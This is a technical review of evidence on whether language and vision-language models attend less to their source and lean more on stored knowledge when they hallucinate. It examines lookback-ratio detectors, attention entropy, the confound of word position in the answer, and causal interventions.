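# Do language models rely less on their input and more on stored knowledge when they hallucinate?

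## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The result is nearly always fluent and often correct, but sometimes a model gives a date that contradicts the document it was given, or describes a bookshop that does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as output that is fluent and grammatical but inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence.

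One popular explanation of hallucination is that the model has stopped using its input and relies instead on its parametric prior, meaning whatever its weights (the numbers that training sets) make likely regardless of the input. This prior includes both stored facts and habits of wording. Some versions add that the model's internal computation becomes compressed as this happens. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) conjectures the core of this idea for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches documents and places them in the input. It proposes that when the documents are relevant and sufficient, an answer is more likely to be a hallucination if the model uses its internal knowledge far more than the documents. *HALMES* (2026) gives much the same account of why vision-language models, which take images as well as text, mention objects that are not in the picture.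 The idea is plausible, but it combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

### Two kinds of hallucination

A contextual hallucination contradicts or goes beyond the source, which is the part of the input that should ground the answer, such as a document or an image. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world, whether or not the model had a source. Either can occur without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is factually correct but still a contextual hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

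Many papers use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the input and "extrinsic" for other cases, but they disagree about the other cases. Alansari and Luqman apply "extrinsic" to additions that can't be checked against the source, while Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the training data. Bang and colleagues also don't count outdated answers as hallucinations. For example, if a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Olympics, its answer is wrong but consistent with that data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Cases like the Mars document test the hypothesis most clearly, because the source and the stored fact lead to different words and readers can see which one the output matches.

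### How a transformer arrives at a word

The language models in this report are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the result at any depth, which is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

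Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. For the current position, it computes a weight for each token so far, with the weights summing to one. It then takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens and adds a transformed version of that average to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. A weight of 0.4 on the token "1932" therefore shows that the head drew on that position, but not what information it copied from there.

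A feed-forward layer processes one position at a time and cannot read from other positions. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that the layer acts as a memory, in which each "key" matches some pattern in the text so far and a corresponding "value" favours the tokens that usually follow. This idea underlies the common practice of estimating use of the source from attention heads and use of stored knowledge from feed-forward layers, as Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) do in *ReDeEP*. The division is only approximate, because feed-forward layers read from the same residual stream that attention heads write to, and so also process what the heads have just fetched from the document. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, also describes a rival hypothesis that attention matters more for storage.

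After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives a rough view of which words would be most probable at that point. The lens can fail, so the model may still encode the right word even when the lens does not show it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

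### One wrong date, three causes

Suppose a document gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but the model's summary gives 1937. The mismatch could have at least three causes.

Perhaps no attention head carried the date from the document to the position where the year had to appear, so the weights supplied a plausible year. The model may instead have retrieved 1932, but a stored association overrode it. The Golden Gate Bridge, which is far more famous, opened in 1937. A third possibility is that the document also mentions a second bridge, which opened in 1937, and the model copied that date. Only the first two explanations fit the hypothesis, because in the third the model relied entirely on the document and confused two entries.

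The finished sentence is the same in all three cases, and some obvious tests can't distinguish them. If a researcher changes 1932 to 1950 in the document, the model will still write 1937 in every case. Deleting the second bridge is more useful, because the answer should then change only if the model had copied its date. The logit lens may help distinguish the other two cases. If 1932 ranks first in the middle layers and then falls, the model had read it.

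Each story has a counterpart in experiments. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes a small set of attention heads that copy relevant passages out of long inputs. With those heads masked, a version of Llama 2 could no longer find a sentence about eating a sandwich at Dolores Park, and fluently suggested going to the beach instead. For the second story, *CoRect* (2026) tracked the rank of the correct answer through the layers and found that in 282 of 500 cases it ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. *CoRect* calls this "parametric suppression", but the result shows only that something displaced the correct answer, and stored knowledge is only one possible cause.

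The third story has the most careful test. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) gave models eight random pairings of a noun with an action word, then 64 random tokens as interference, then a question about one noun. The pairings were new on every trial, so stored knowledge could not supply the answer. Models still got many trials wrong. On those trials, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, picked out the correct pairing about 32% of the time on average, against a baseline of 12.5%. So a model can hold the right information and fail to use it even when no stored fact conflicts with it. Such an error would look like an override to anyone who checked only whether the right answer was present inside the model.

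### Five claims

The claim that attention to the source falls is the easiest to check, because an open model exposes its attention weights. A common measure is the lookback ratio, which is the average attention per source token divided by the sum of that average and the average per generated token. At 0.5, an attention head gives source tokens and generated tokens equal weight on average. The claim gains support if the ratio is lower at false words than at correct words in comparable places, and fails if it is equal or higher. A low ratio does not by itself show reliance on stored knowledge, because the attention may have moved to the answer's own earlier words or to an attention sink, a token (often the first) that collects much weight while carrying little meaning. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) nonetheless treats low attention to the input as a likely sign of reliance on internal priors.

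A different claim is that attention spreads out during hallucination. The usual measure is attention entropy, −Σ a log a over a head's weights a. It is 0 when one token gets all the weight, 0.69 when two tokens share it equally, and 4.61 when a hundred do. *HalluShift++* (2025) uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and associates low values, which mean scattered attention, with hallucination. Whether attention spreads out is independent of whether attention to the source falls. For example, a head that moves all its weight from a long document to one earlier word of the answer attends less to the source, but its attention becomes more concentrated. For the claim to hold, entropy would need to be higher at false words than at true ones when the number of available tokens is the same. The number has to match because the maximum possible entropy, log n for n tokens, rises as the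 text gets longer. Equal or lower entropy at false words would count against the claim.

Whether the output depends less on the source is a question about behaviour, which can be tested by changing the source. Yeh and colleagues swap the retrieved documents for random ones and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) removes a document and measures the drop in per-token log-likelihood of the answer the model had already written. In the bridge case, suppose the year is one token and "1937" has probability 0.60 with the document. If the probability is still 0.55 without the document, the drop is log(0.60/0.55), or 0.09, and the document hardly mattered. If it falls to 0.05, the drop is 2.48, which suggests that the model copied the year from the document. The claim predicts smaller drops for false words than for correct ones, and it is wrong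 if the drops are just as large.

Measuring attention cannot replace this test. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes older experiments in which removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes ruined the prediction. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) trained small transformers on records that later records overwrite, so that only the last value is correct. On every example, the blocks of text that received most of the attention included at least one outdated record. The models spread 90% of their attention over 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, but masking blocks showed that only about one and a half mattered to the answer.

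The other claim is that stored knowledge contributes more when a model hallucinates. A crude check is to ask the question without the document. If the model still favours 1937, a stored association could have caused the error. If it doesn't, there is no sign of a stored association that could have overridden the document. Yeh and colleagues look inside the model and measure how late in its layers the eventual word becomes the top candidate. They interpret a later layer as heavier use of stored knowledge. They object that earlier scores of this type predicted hallucination, but nobody had shown that they measured knowledge use. Their own score passed one sensible check, since it was higher without documents in all four models they tried. The claim would be supported if stored associations contributed more to the false word than they do to words in comparable text without hallucinations. Showing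 that the model depends less on the source isn't enough, because a model can lose track of a document and have nothing in particular stored to put in its place.

The vaguest claim is that the computation is compressed. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to measure this. It trains transcoders, which approximate the model's feed-forward layers using only 64 active features out of 40,960, and traces the paths by which those features lead to a word. Compression would then mean activity concentrated in fewer features, shorter paths, or links to nearer tokens. The claim has no support if none of these measures changes during hallucination, or if they change equally in correct answers of similar length and difficulty. Even a positive result would not show whether the model relied on its input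 or on stored knowledge, since copying a word straight from a document may well be a very simple computation.

### Four strengths of evidence

Most studies compare hallucinated text with sound text, and an average difference is the weakest result such a comparison can yield. Damianos and colleagues analysed 150 answers from Gemma 3-4B-IT, a small Google model. The entropy of feature use averaged 3.71 in hallucinated answers and 3.75 in correct ones. The difference is statistically significant but only about 1%, so it is almost no help in judging any single answer.

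A usable detector is a stronger result. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated case above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5. In the same study, a combination of five structural measures, including that entropy, reached 0.68, which is better than chance but too low to rely on.

A method can score well for the wrong reason, so a difference that survives controls is stronger evidence. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) points out that some popular benchmarks put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a plain comparison of the two texts scored 0.98 without looking inside any model. On RAGTruth, where models wrote freely and experts labelled the results afterwards, all 22 detection methods tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found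 that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. Controlling for position in the answer can even reverse a finding. When *HaloProbe* (2026) compared words at the same position in answers from the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image was often as high for hallucinated objects as for real ones, or higher.

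To show a cause, researchers have to intervene on the model. They can mask an attention head, dampen a layer, or use activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. For example, they might copy a state from a run where the model wrote 1932 into one where it wrote 1937, to see whether the output changes to 1932. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that correlations do not support claims about interventions, however well they predict. It also argues that an intervention shows only that editing a component changes behaviour under the tested conditions. The retrieval-head experiment, for example, shows that a model hallucinates when it cannot fetch a passage, but not that ordinary hallucinations in undamaged models start that way.

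Interventions need their own controls, because almost any large disturbance changes the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) lists four properties that researchers often conflate: a variable can be present in a model, attributed an effect, open to perturbation, or causally used. None of these implies the next. Ravulapalli and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their pairing task. They shifted the model's internal state towards the answer that the probe had decoded, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. A shift of equal size in a random direction corrected fewer errors.

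### Questions without a source, and priors that are right

All of this assumes that the prompt includes a source. Many prompts contain only a question, which makes it hard to say what "grounded in the input" means. The words "When did the bridge open?" do not contain the answer, so strong attention to them is not evidence that the answer is accurate. A researcher also cannot swap the source while keeping the question fixed. Bang and colleagues note that such answers are hard to verify, since the supporting text could be anywhere in the training data. In one of their examples, the prompt is a request to describe Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections. The description is invented, even though it depends heavily on the prompt for the shop's name, city and trade.

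When a model has no source to draw on, the facts in its correct answers also come from stored knowledge, so removing reliance on that knowledge would remove those answers along with the false ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model uses its stored knowledge too little. A model that knows who directed *The Dark Knight* stops giving the right answer when an unrelated passage about medieval poetry is placed before the question. Earlier work cited in the paper found that models disregarded what they had learned in over 60% of such cases, whether or not the added text was relevant.

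Priors help even when a source is present. *FADE* (2026) measured how far attention and feed-forward layers pushed a vision-language model towards the correct answer in 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. Attention pushed towards the correct answer in both groups, by 1.2 in the correct predictions and 0.8 in the wrong ones on the paper's scale. Feed-forward layers 16 to 22 pushed towards it by 8.4 when the model was correct and away from it by 3.5 when it was wrong. These layers, where *FADE* locates language priors, had a larger effect in the correct predictions, although ten errors is a very small sample. A measure that records only the size of their contribution, and not which word they favour, could rate correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones.

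## Do text models attend less to their source when they hallucinate?

Most tests of falling attention in text models use the lookback ratio, which *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Its detector, a simple classifier that takes the ratio from every attention head as input, identified hallucinated text fairly well. The detector can succeed even if attention to the source does not fall overall, so its success doesn't show that models attend less to their source when they hallucinate, though later papers often cite it as evidence of this.

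### How the ratio works

The ratio compares average attention per source token with average attention per generated token. If a head gives a share S of its attention to N source tokens and a share G to n generated tokens, then

lookback ratio = (S/N) / (S/N + G/n)

If a document has 900 tokens, the answer so far has 100, and the head gives the document 0.9 of its attention and the answer 0.1, the average token in either group gets 0.001 and the ratio is 0.5. If the answer then grows to 300 tokens and the shares stay the same, the average document token still gets 0.001, but the average answer token gets only 0.00033. The ratio rises to 0.75, even though the head attends to the document as much as before.

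The document's plain share of attention has the opposite problem. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, the ratio stays at 0.5 at any length, but the document's share falls from 0.90 to 0.75 as the answer grows from 100 to 300 tokens. With either measure, a fair comparison of false and true words has to account for how far into the answer they appear.

Papers also define the ratio differently. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, print the fraction inverted, so a high value means more attention to the answer. Chuang and colleagues count the whole prompt as source, including the instructions and the question, while *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) computes a separate ratio for each retrieved passage.

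The choice matters because the biggest attention sink is usually the first token of the prompt. *AttnComp* (2025) measured attention to that token in 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. This attention was fairly stable across different sets of retrieved documents, but rose substantially when random documents replaced them. If a head moves 0.3 of its attention from the documents to the first token, a whole-prompt ratio does not change.

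### The original experiment

Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, and the answer was in the middle one. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the phrases that the source text did not support. It classified 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as correct. Human evaluators agreed with its labels on 97% of 70 sampled summaries and 94% of 50 sampled answers.

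LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every generated token yields 1,024 lookback ratios. The researchers averaged these over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, to separate hallucinated stretches from sound ones. When the stretches were phrases that GPT-4o had marked, AUROC was 0.912 on questions and 0.888 on summaries. This test is easier than actual use, where the start and end of a suspicious phrase are not given. In a harder test, the researchers slid a window of eight tokens along the answer and counted the window as hallucinated if any token in it was. AUROC fell to about 0.66 when the classifier was trained on questions and tested on windows from summaries, or the reverse. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states did worse there, at 0.56 to 0.59.

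Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, reused the same data but ensured that no text appeared in both the training and test sets. Scoring one token at a time, Lookback Lens reached 0.708 on questions and 0.719 on summaries. In the original paper, it scored 0.871 and 0.853 on windows within a task. Single tokens are harder to judge than windows, which may explain part of the gap. But a classifier on internal states fell much further, from 0.974 on both tasks to 0.730 and 0.713, so shared text probably inflated some of the original scores.

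Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to guide the model's writing. The model generates eight continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier scores them by their lookback ratios, and the model keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats the process. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%, even though the classifier was trained on a different set of news summaries. However, the method only discards low-scoring continuations and never changes the model's attention, so it does not show that more attention to the source would have prevented the errors.

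### Why a good score does not mean that attention falls

The classifier assigns each head its own weight, w, and computes

P(sound) = σ(w₁·LR₁ + w₂·LR₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄·LR₁₀₂₄ + b)

where LR is a head's lookback ratio, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Nothing forces the weights to be positive. Imagine a model with two heads, whose ratios are 0.6 and 0.4 in sound text and 0.4 and 0.6 in hallucinated text. The average is 0.5 in both. With weights of 5 and −5 and b at zero, the classifier gives the sound text a probability of 0.73 and the hallucinated text 0.27. It separates them perfectly, although attention to the source has not fallen on average.

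Something like this seems to happen in the real detector. Chuang and colleagues sorted attention heads by their weights in the classifier and tested subsets of them on marked phrases from a task the classifier had not trained on. More attention to the source counts as a sign of sound text in positive heads and as a sign of hallucination in negative heads. When the classifier had trained on questions and was tested on summaries, the 100 most positive heads scored 0.754, the 100 most negative scored 0.744, and the 100 with the largest weights of either sign scored 0.828. When it had trained on summaries and was tested on questions, the scores were 0.744, 0.730 and 0.811.

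The researchers conjecture that positive heads ground the text in the source, while negative heads keep the answer self-consistent and so should attend to earlier parts of it. In a plot of the ten strongest heads of each kind, the ratios of the positive heads fell and those of the negative heads rose slightly while the model wrote the invented phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century".

A negative weight does not prove that a head attends more to the source during hallucination, either. When heads carry overlapping information, a regression can give one of them a negative weight only to correct for another. Comparing the ratios themselves is a better way to find out whether attention falls.

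The lookback ratio also helps detect hallucinations when the model has no document to ignore, which is another reason for doubt. Binkowski and colleagues trained lookback classifiers for four open models on seven datasets. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, where the models answered from memory and had no passage to ignore, and 0.77 to 0.78 on SQuAD v2, where they had a passage to read. The datasets differ in difficulty, so the order of the scores means little.

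### Later tests

Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, measured attention to the source more directly. Their simplest method adds up each head's attention on the passage, leaving out the instructions, the question and the generated text. They then trained the same kind of classifier as Chuang and colleagues on the sums. They also retrained Lookback Lens with their own prompts. The AUROC scores for Llama 2 were:

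| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens, retrained | Summed passage attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (NQ) | Questions (HotPotQA) | 0.752 | 0.723 |
| Questions (NQ) | Summaries (XSum) | 0.643 | 0.670 |
| Questions (NQ) | Summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| Summaries (CNN/DM) | Summaries (XSum) | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| Summaries (CNN/DM) | Questions (HotPotQA) | 0.523 | 0.724 |
| Summaries (CNN/DM) | Questions (NQ) | 0.521 | 0.660 |

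When trained on summaries and tested on answers to questions, Lookback Lens performed close to chance, whereas the original paper reported 0.66 for the same transfer. Matys and colleagues suspect that counting the system prompt and the question as source makes the ratio fragile when prompts change. Attention to the passage alone was more robust, which suggests that it carries some real information about hallucination.

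Their classifier also weights heads freely, but they compared the heads one at a time as well. For each head, they tested whether mean attention to the passage was higher in non-hallucinated text than in hallucinated text. It was on most of the datasets and models, and on some datasets this held for almost every head. This is the most direct support for the claim among the studies described here. However, attention to the passage falls as the answer gets longer, which the researchers note and correct for in their classifier with an extra feature. The head-by-head test compares plain averages, so if hallucinations tend to come late in an answer, position could explain some or all of the difference.

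Lookback Lens got its worst result in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025), which scored detectors on RAGTruth by F1. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are truly hallucinated with the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 100. Lookback Lens scored between 0 and 20.5, the lowest of any method compared, while the paper's own detector scored between about 40 and 56.

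This result is only weak evidence about attention. Only about 5% of the tokens in the question-answering set were hallucinated, and about 3% in the summaries, and Lookback Lens had learned to label almost every token as sound. A classifier can fail in this way and still rank hallucinated tokens above sound ones, which is what AUROC measures. The experiment also measured attention in models that had not written the text. RAGTruth contains text by GPT-4, Llama 2 and others, but Ogasa and Arase fed it to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and recorded the attention of those models. This is practical for checking the output of closed models, but it cannot show whether the model that wrote a false sentence had attended to its source.

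Their own detector finds many hallucinations using only attention within the answer, not attention to the source. It measures how much attention each token receives from later ones, how evenly that attention is spread, and how widely the token distributes its own. Adding lookback ratios to the detector brought no improvement.

If a pattern reflects something general about hallucination, it should carry over from one model to another. Chuang and colleagues had some success moving a detector from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version, though they first had to fit a regression that mapped one model's attention heads to the other's. On marked phrases from question answering, the transferred detector scored 0.806, compared with 0.933 for one trained directly on the larger model.

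*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows why some translation between models is necessary. The numbering of attention heads is arbitrary, because shuffling the heads within a layer, along with the weights that process their output, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In one example, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B both described a restaurant as open from Monday to Sunday, though the data in the prompt listed it as closed on Mondays. With heads paired by layer and number, the two models' lookback ratios at the word "Sunday" had a correlation of 0.04. Across 104 such words, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

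These correlations explain why a detector fails on a new model, but they aren't evidence for or against the claim that attention falls, because they compare the levels of the ratios rather than how the ratios change. Every head in both models could attend less to the source at false words, and the levels could still be uncorrelated because the heads had different baseline ratios.

The researchers then trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. They used RAGTruth's three tasks, and their main detector, also called LEMON, analyses the whole pattern of attention between tokens in a way that does not depend on how the heads are numbered. The average AUROC scores were:

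| Detector | AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens with matched heads | 0.571 |
| Token probabilities only | 0.598 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

So attention contains a signal that different models share, and lookback ratios capture little of it. That signal may not be neglect of the source. LEMON detectors trained only on tasks with a source averaged 0.677 on ten other models that were answering questions from memory, almost as high as before. If LEMON mainly detected low attention to the source, it should have done much worse when there was no source.

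### Heads that look away from the answer

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) found heads whose attention to recently generated words drops at a false word. If a hallucinating model turned from the source to its own text, that attention should rise. When they asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*, the model answered a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 had given consistently high attention to the token just before the one it was processing, but that attention dropped sharply at "falcon".

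The researchers saw the same pattern in averages. The heads that usually attend most to the preceding token gave it clearly more attention in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid this difference. The gap was largest for the immediately preceding token, smaller for the one before that and almost zero further back. The researchers also found examples of this drop in attention in summaries and translations, and in every model they tested.

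In such a head, the lookback ratio can rise at a false word. Suppose again that the source has 900 tokens and the answer 100, and that 0.6 of the head's attention goes to the answer. Its ratio is 0.07. If its attention to the answer drops to 0.2 and the rest moves to the prompt, the ratio becomes 0.31. A negative weight on this head would help a lookback classifier, which fits Chuang and colleagues' conjecture about heads that keep an answer consistent.

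Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a hallucinating model relies on general expectations about what usually comes next, and so attends less to its immediate context. They did not test this interpretation by changing the attention. Their detector, RAUQ, combines the model's confidence in the current token with the confidence carried over from the preceding one, scaled by the attention between them. For models tuned to follow instructions, confidence in the current token gets a weight of 0.9, leaving only 0.1 for the part that involves attention.

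Some evidence points the other way. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) replaces attention weights with relevance scores, which estimate how much each earlier token contributed to a prediction by tracing it back through the whole network. In its examples, linking words depend mainly on words generated earlier in the same sentence, while words with more content also draw on distant context. Hallucinated words followed the same pattern as linking words. The evidence is a few heat maps. It does not directly contradict the falcon result, because the paper measures contributions to the prediction instead of the attention of selected heads. But together the two papers make it hard to believe that attention shifts in the same way in all heads when a model hallucinates.

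### What a weight leaves out

The effect of an attention weight also depends on the length of the token vector it scales. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. Binkowski and colleagues note that attention sinks often have short vectors, so a head can put most of its attention on the first token with little effect on the output. Correcting for this may not matter much for detection. When Ogasa and Arase multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, their detector's F1 changed from 56.3 to 55.6 on questions and from 42.7 to 44.5 on summaries.

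A deeper problem is that each position in the network soon holds information from other tokens as well as its own. *The Map of Misbelief* cites 2020 work by Abnar and Zuidema, which found that raw attention becomes harder to interpret in later layers, where it often evens out and correlates only weakly with other measures of importance. Attention to the answer therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model is using stored knowledge. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) explicitly treats it that way, calling attention to generated tokens "parametric attention". Suppose a model has written "The bridge opened in", and a head copied the date 1932 from the document while the model was processing the word "bridge". A head in a later layer could then get the date by attending to "bridge". Its lookback ratio would be low, although the model was using the document.

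Attention weights are most informative when they are close to zero. If no head in any layer gives any weight to the document while the model writes the year, the model takes no information directly from the document at that step, so the year can only have come from stored knowledge or through an earlier position. High weights are less informative because heads can attend to the correct part of a document and the model can still hallucinate, as Sun and colleagues found in *ReDeEP*.

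## Is falling attention a sign of hallucination or of a later position in the answer?

Vision-language models make it easier to test whether attention to the source falls, because the source is an image that the model receives as a fixed block of tokens. Researchers can also check every object in a caption against a list of what the image contains. Most of the vision studies below use photographs from COCO, a collection that comes with such lists, and CHAIR, a program that marks an object word as hallucinated if the object is not on the list.

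### The case for fading attention

Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer. In *Attention Reallocation*, Tu, Ye and colleagues (2025) added up the attention that each new token in Qwen2-VL gave to the image and to the text already written, then averaged the sums over all layers. They found that attention shifted from the image to the generated text, and they argue that this leads to hallucination. In the last layer, text vectors differ markedly from image vectors. As a head attends more to generated text, its output moves towards the text vectors, and the next word depends more on what usually follows such text. In one of their examples, the model mentions people in a picture of cars and buildings.

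As with documents, attention to the image falls partly because the answer gets longer. Most of the vision studies measure the image's total share of attention instead of the lookback ratio, and that share shrinks with each new token even if a head spreads its attention evenly across all tokens.

Hallucinated objects also tend to appear late. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that hallucinated words clustered in the later part of answers, where image attention was low. Words in the lowest 30% by image attention were hallucinations much more often than the rest. Similarly, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 28% of the object words with the least image attention were hallucinations, compared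 with 9–12% of those with more. This study used attention scores from before the step that makes a head's weights sum to one, so the arithmetic above can't explain the difference, although position still could.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*. They compared 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. In layers 5 to 18, where they think the model gathers visual information, it attended significantly more to the image when generating words for real objects. Their detector, SVAR, sums image attention over those layers, and they reported an AUROC of up to 0.74.

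*IKOD* (2025) measured both position and attention in eight models. Depending on the model, hallucinated objects came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones, but their average image attention was only 0.1% to 9.7% lower.

None of these comparisons held position fixed. Suppose attention to the image falls with every word of a caption, and hallucinations come late for some unrelated reason. Hallucinated words would then have lower image attention on average, even if true and hallucinated words at the same position did not differ in attention.

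### Comparing words at the same position

*HaloProbe* tested this possibility on captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 5,000 images. It averaged image attention over layers 5 to 18, as Jiang and colleagues had, but counted only the 20 image patches with the most attention. Over whole captions, correct words had more image attention than hallucinated ones. But when words in the same position were compared, hallucinated words had at least as much as correct ones in most positions.

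This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Some invented numbers show how it works:

| | Attention if early | Attention if late | Share of words that are early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated words | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Average attention to the input is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26 for correct words and 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16 for hallucinated words. Attention is higher for hallucinated words both early and late in the answer, but their average is lower because most of them come late, when attention is low for all words.

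Repetition distorts the comparison too. Captions often mention a real object several times but usually mention a hallucinated one only once, and models attend more to the image on the first mention than on later ones. At any given position, a larger share of hallucinated words are first mentions, which raises their average attention. When *HaloProbe* compared only first mentions at the same position, the two groups had about equal attention. This suggests that hallucinated words get about as much image attention as correct ones, and that their higher average comes largely from the repetition of real objects.

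Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, using a broader average. They compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated outputs from LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaging image attention over every head in every layer. Whether they measured it at the latest token or over the 32 most recent text tokens, the two distributions largely overlapped, and hallucinated outputs showed no significant drop. They don't describe matching the groups by position. That probably doesn't explain the result, because if hallucinations came later, the lack of matching would have made their image attention look lower.

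### Position as a detector

If attention scores mostly reflect position, then position alone should detect hallucinations about as well. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on six open models. They counted only the first mention of each object, which removes the problem of repetition. Their baseline used nothing except how far into the caption a word appeared. They compared it with SVAR and with PAS, a score that adds up attention to the text already written. The AUROC scores were:

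| Model | Position alone | SVAR (attention to image) | PAS (attention to generated text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.771 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.749 |
| Average | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.812 |

Two detectors can get similar scores by measuring different things, so Chen and colleagues also edited the captions. They took object words from the fifth sentence or later in captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B, deleted all the earlier sentences and recalculated the scores. Neither the words nor the image changed, so a false word was still false, but the words were now less likely to be hallucinations according to both attention scores, SVAR and PAS. In a second version, the researchers replaced the earlier sentences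 with text that contained no information about the image, which kept each word's position roughly the same while removing the content before it. Comparing the two versions, they estimated that position accounted for 93% of the fall in SVAR's score and 98% of the fall in PAS's.

They then gave the model a blank grey image along with the caption it had written for the real image. Both scores still separated real from hallucinated objects almost as well as before, which they should not have done if they measured whether the image supported each word.

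On the newer models (InternVL2, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4), SVAR beat position by 0.04 to 0.05, so position alone can't account for its performance there. *HaloProbe*'s comparison at matched positions used LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models where SVAR did worse than position. Image attention may therefore be more informative in some models than in others.

### Why later words are more often false

Chen and colleagues suggest that models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small, unclear ones later. Later words would then be false more often because they name objects that are harder to recognise. To test whether the usual order matters, they asked models to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. Hallucinations moved towards the start of the caption, and on LLaVA-1.5-13B both attention scores fell to near chance.

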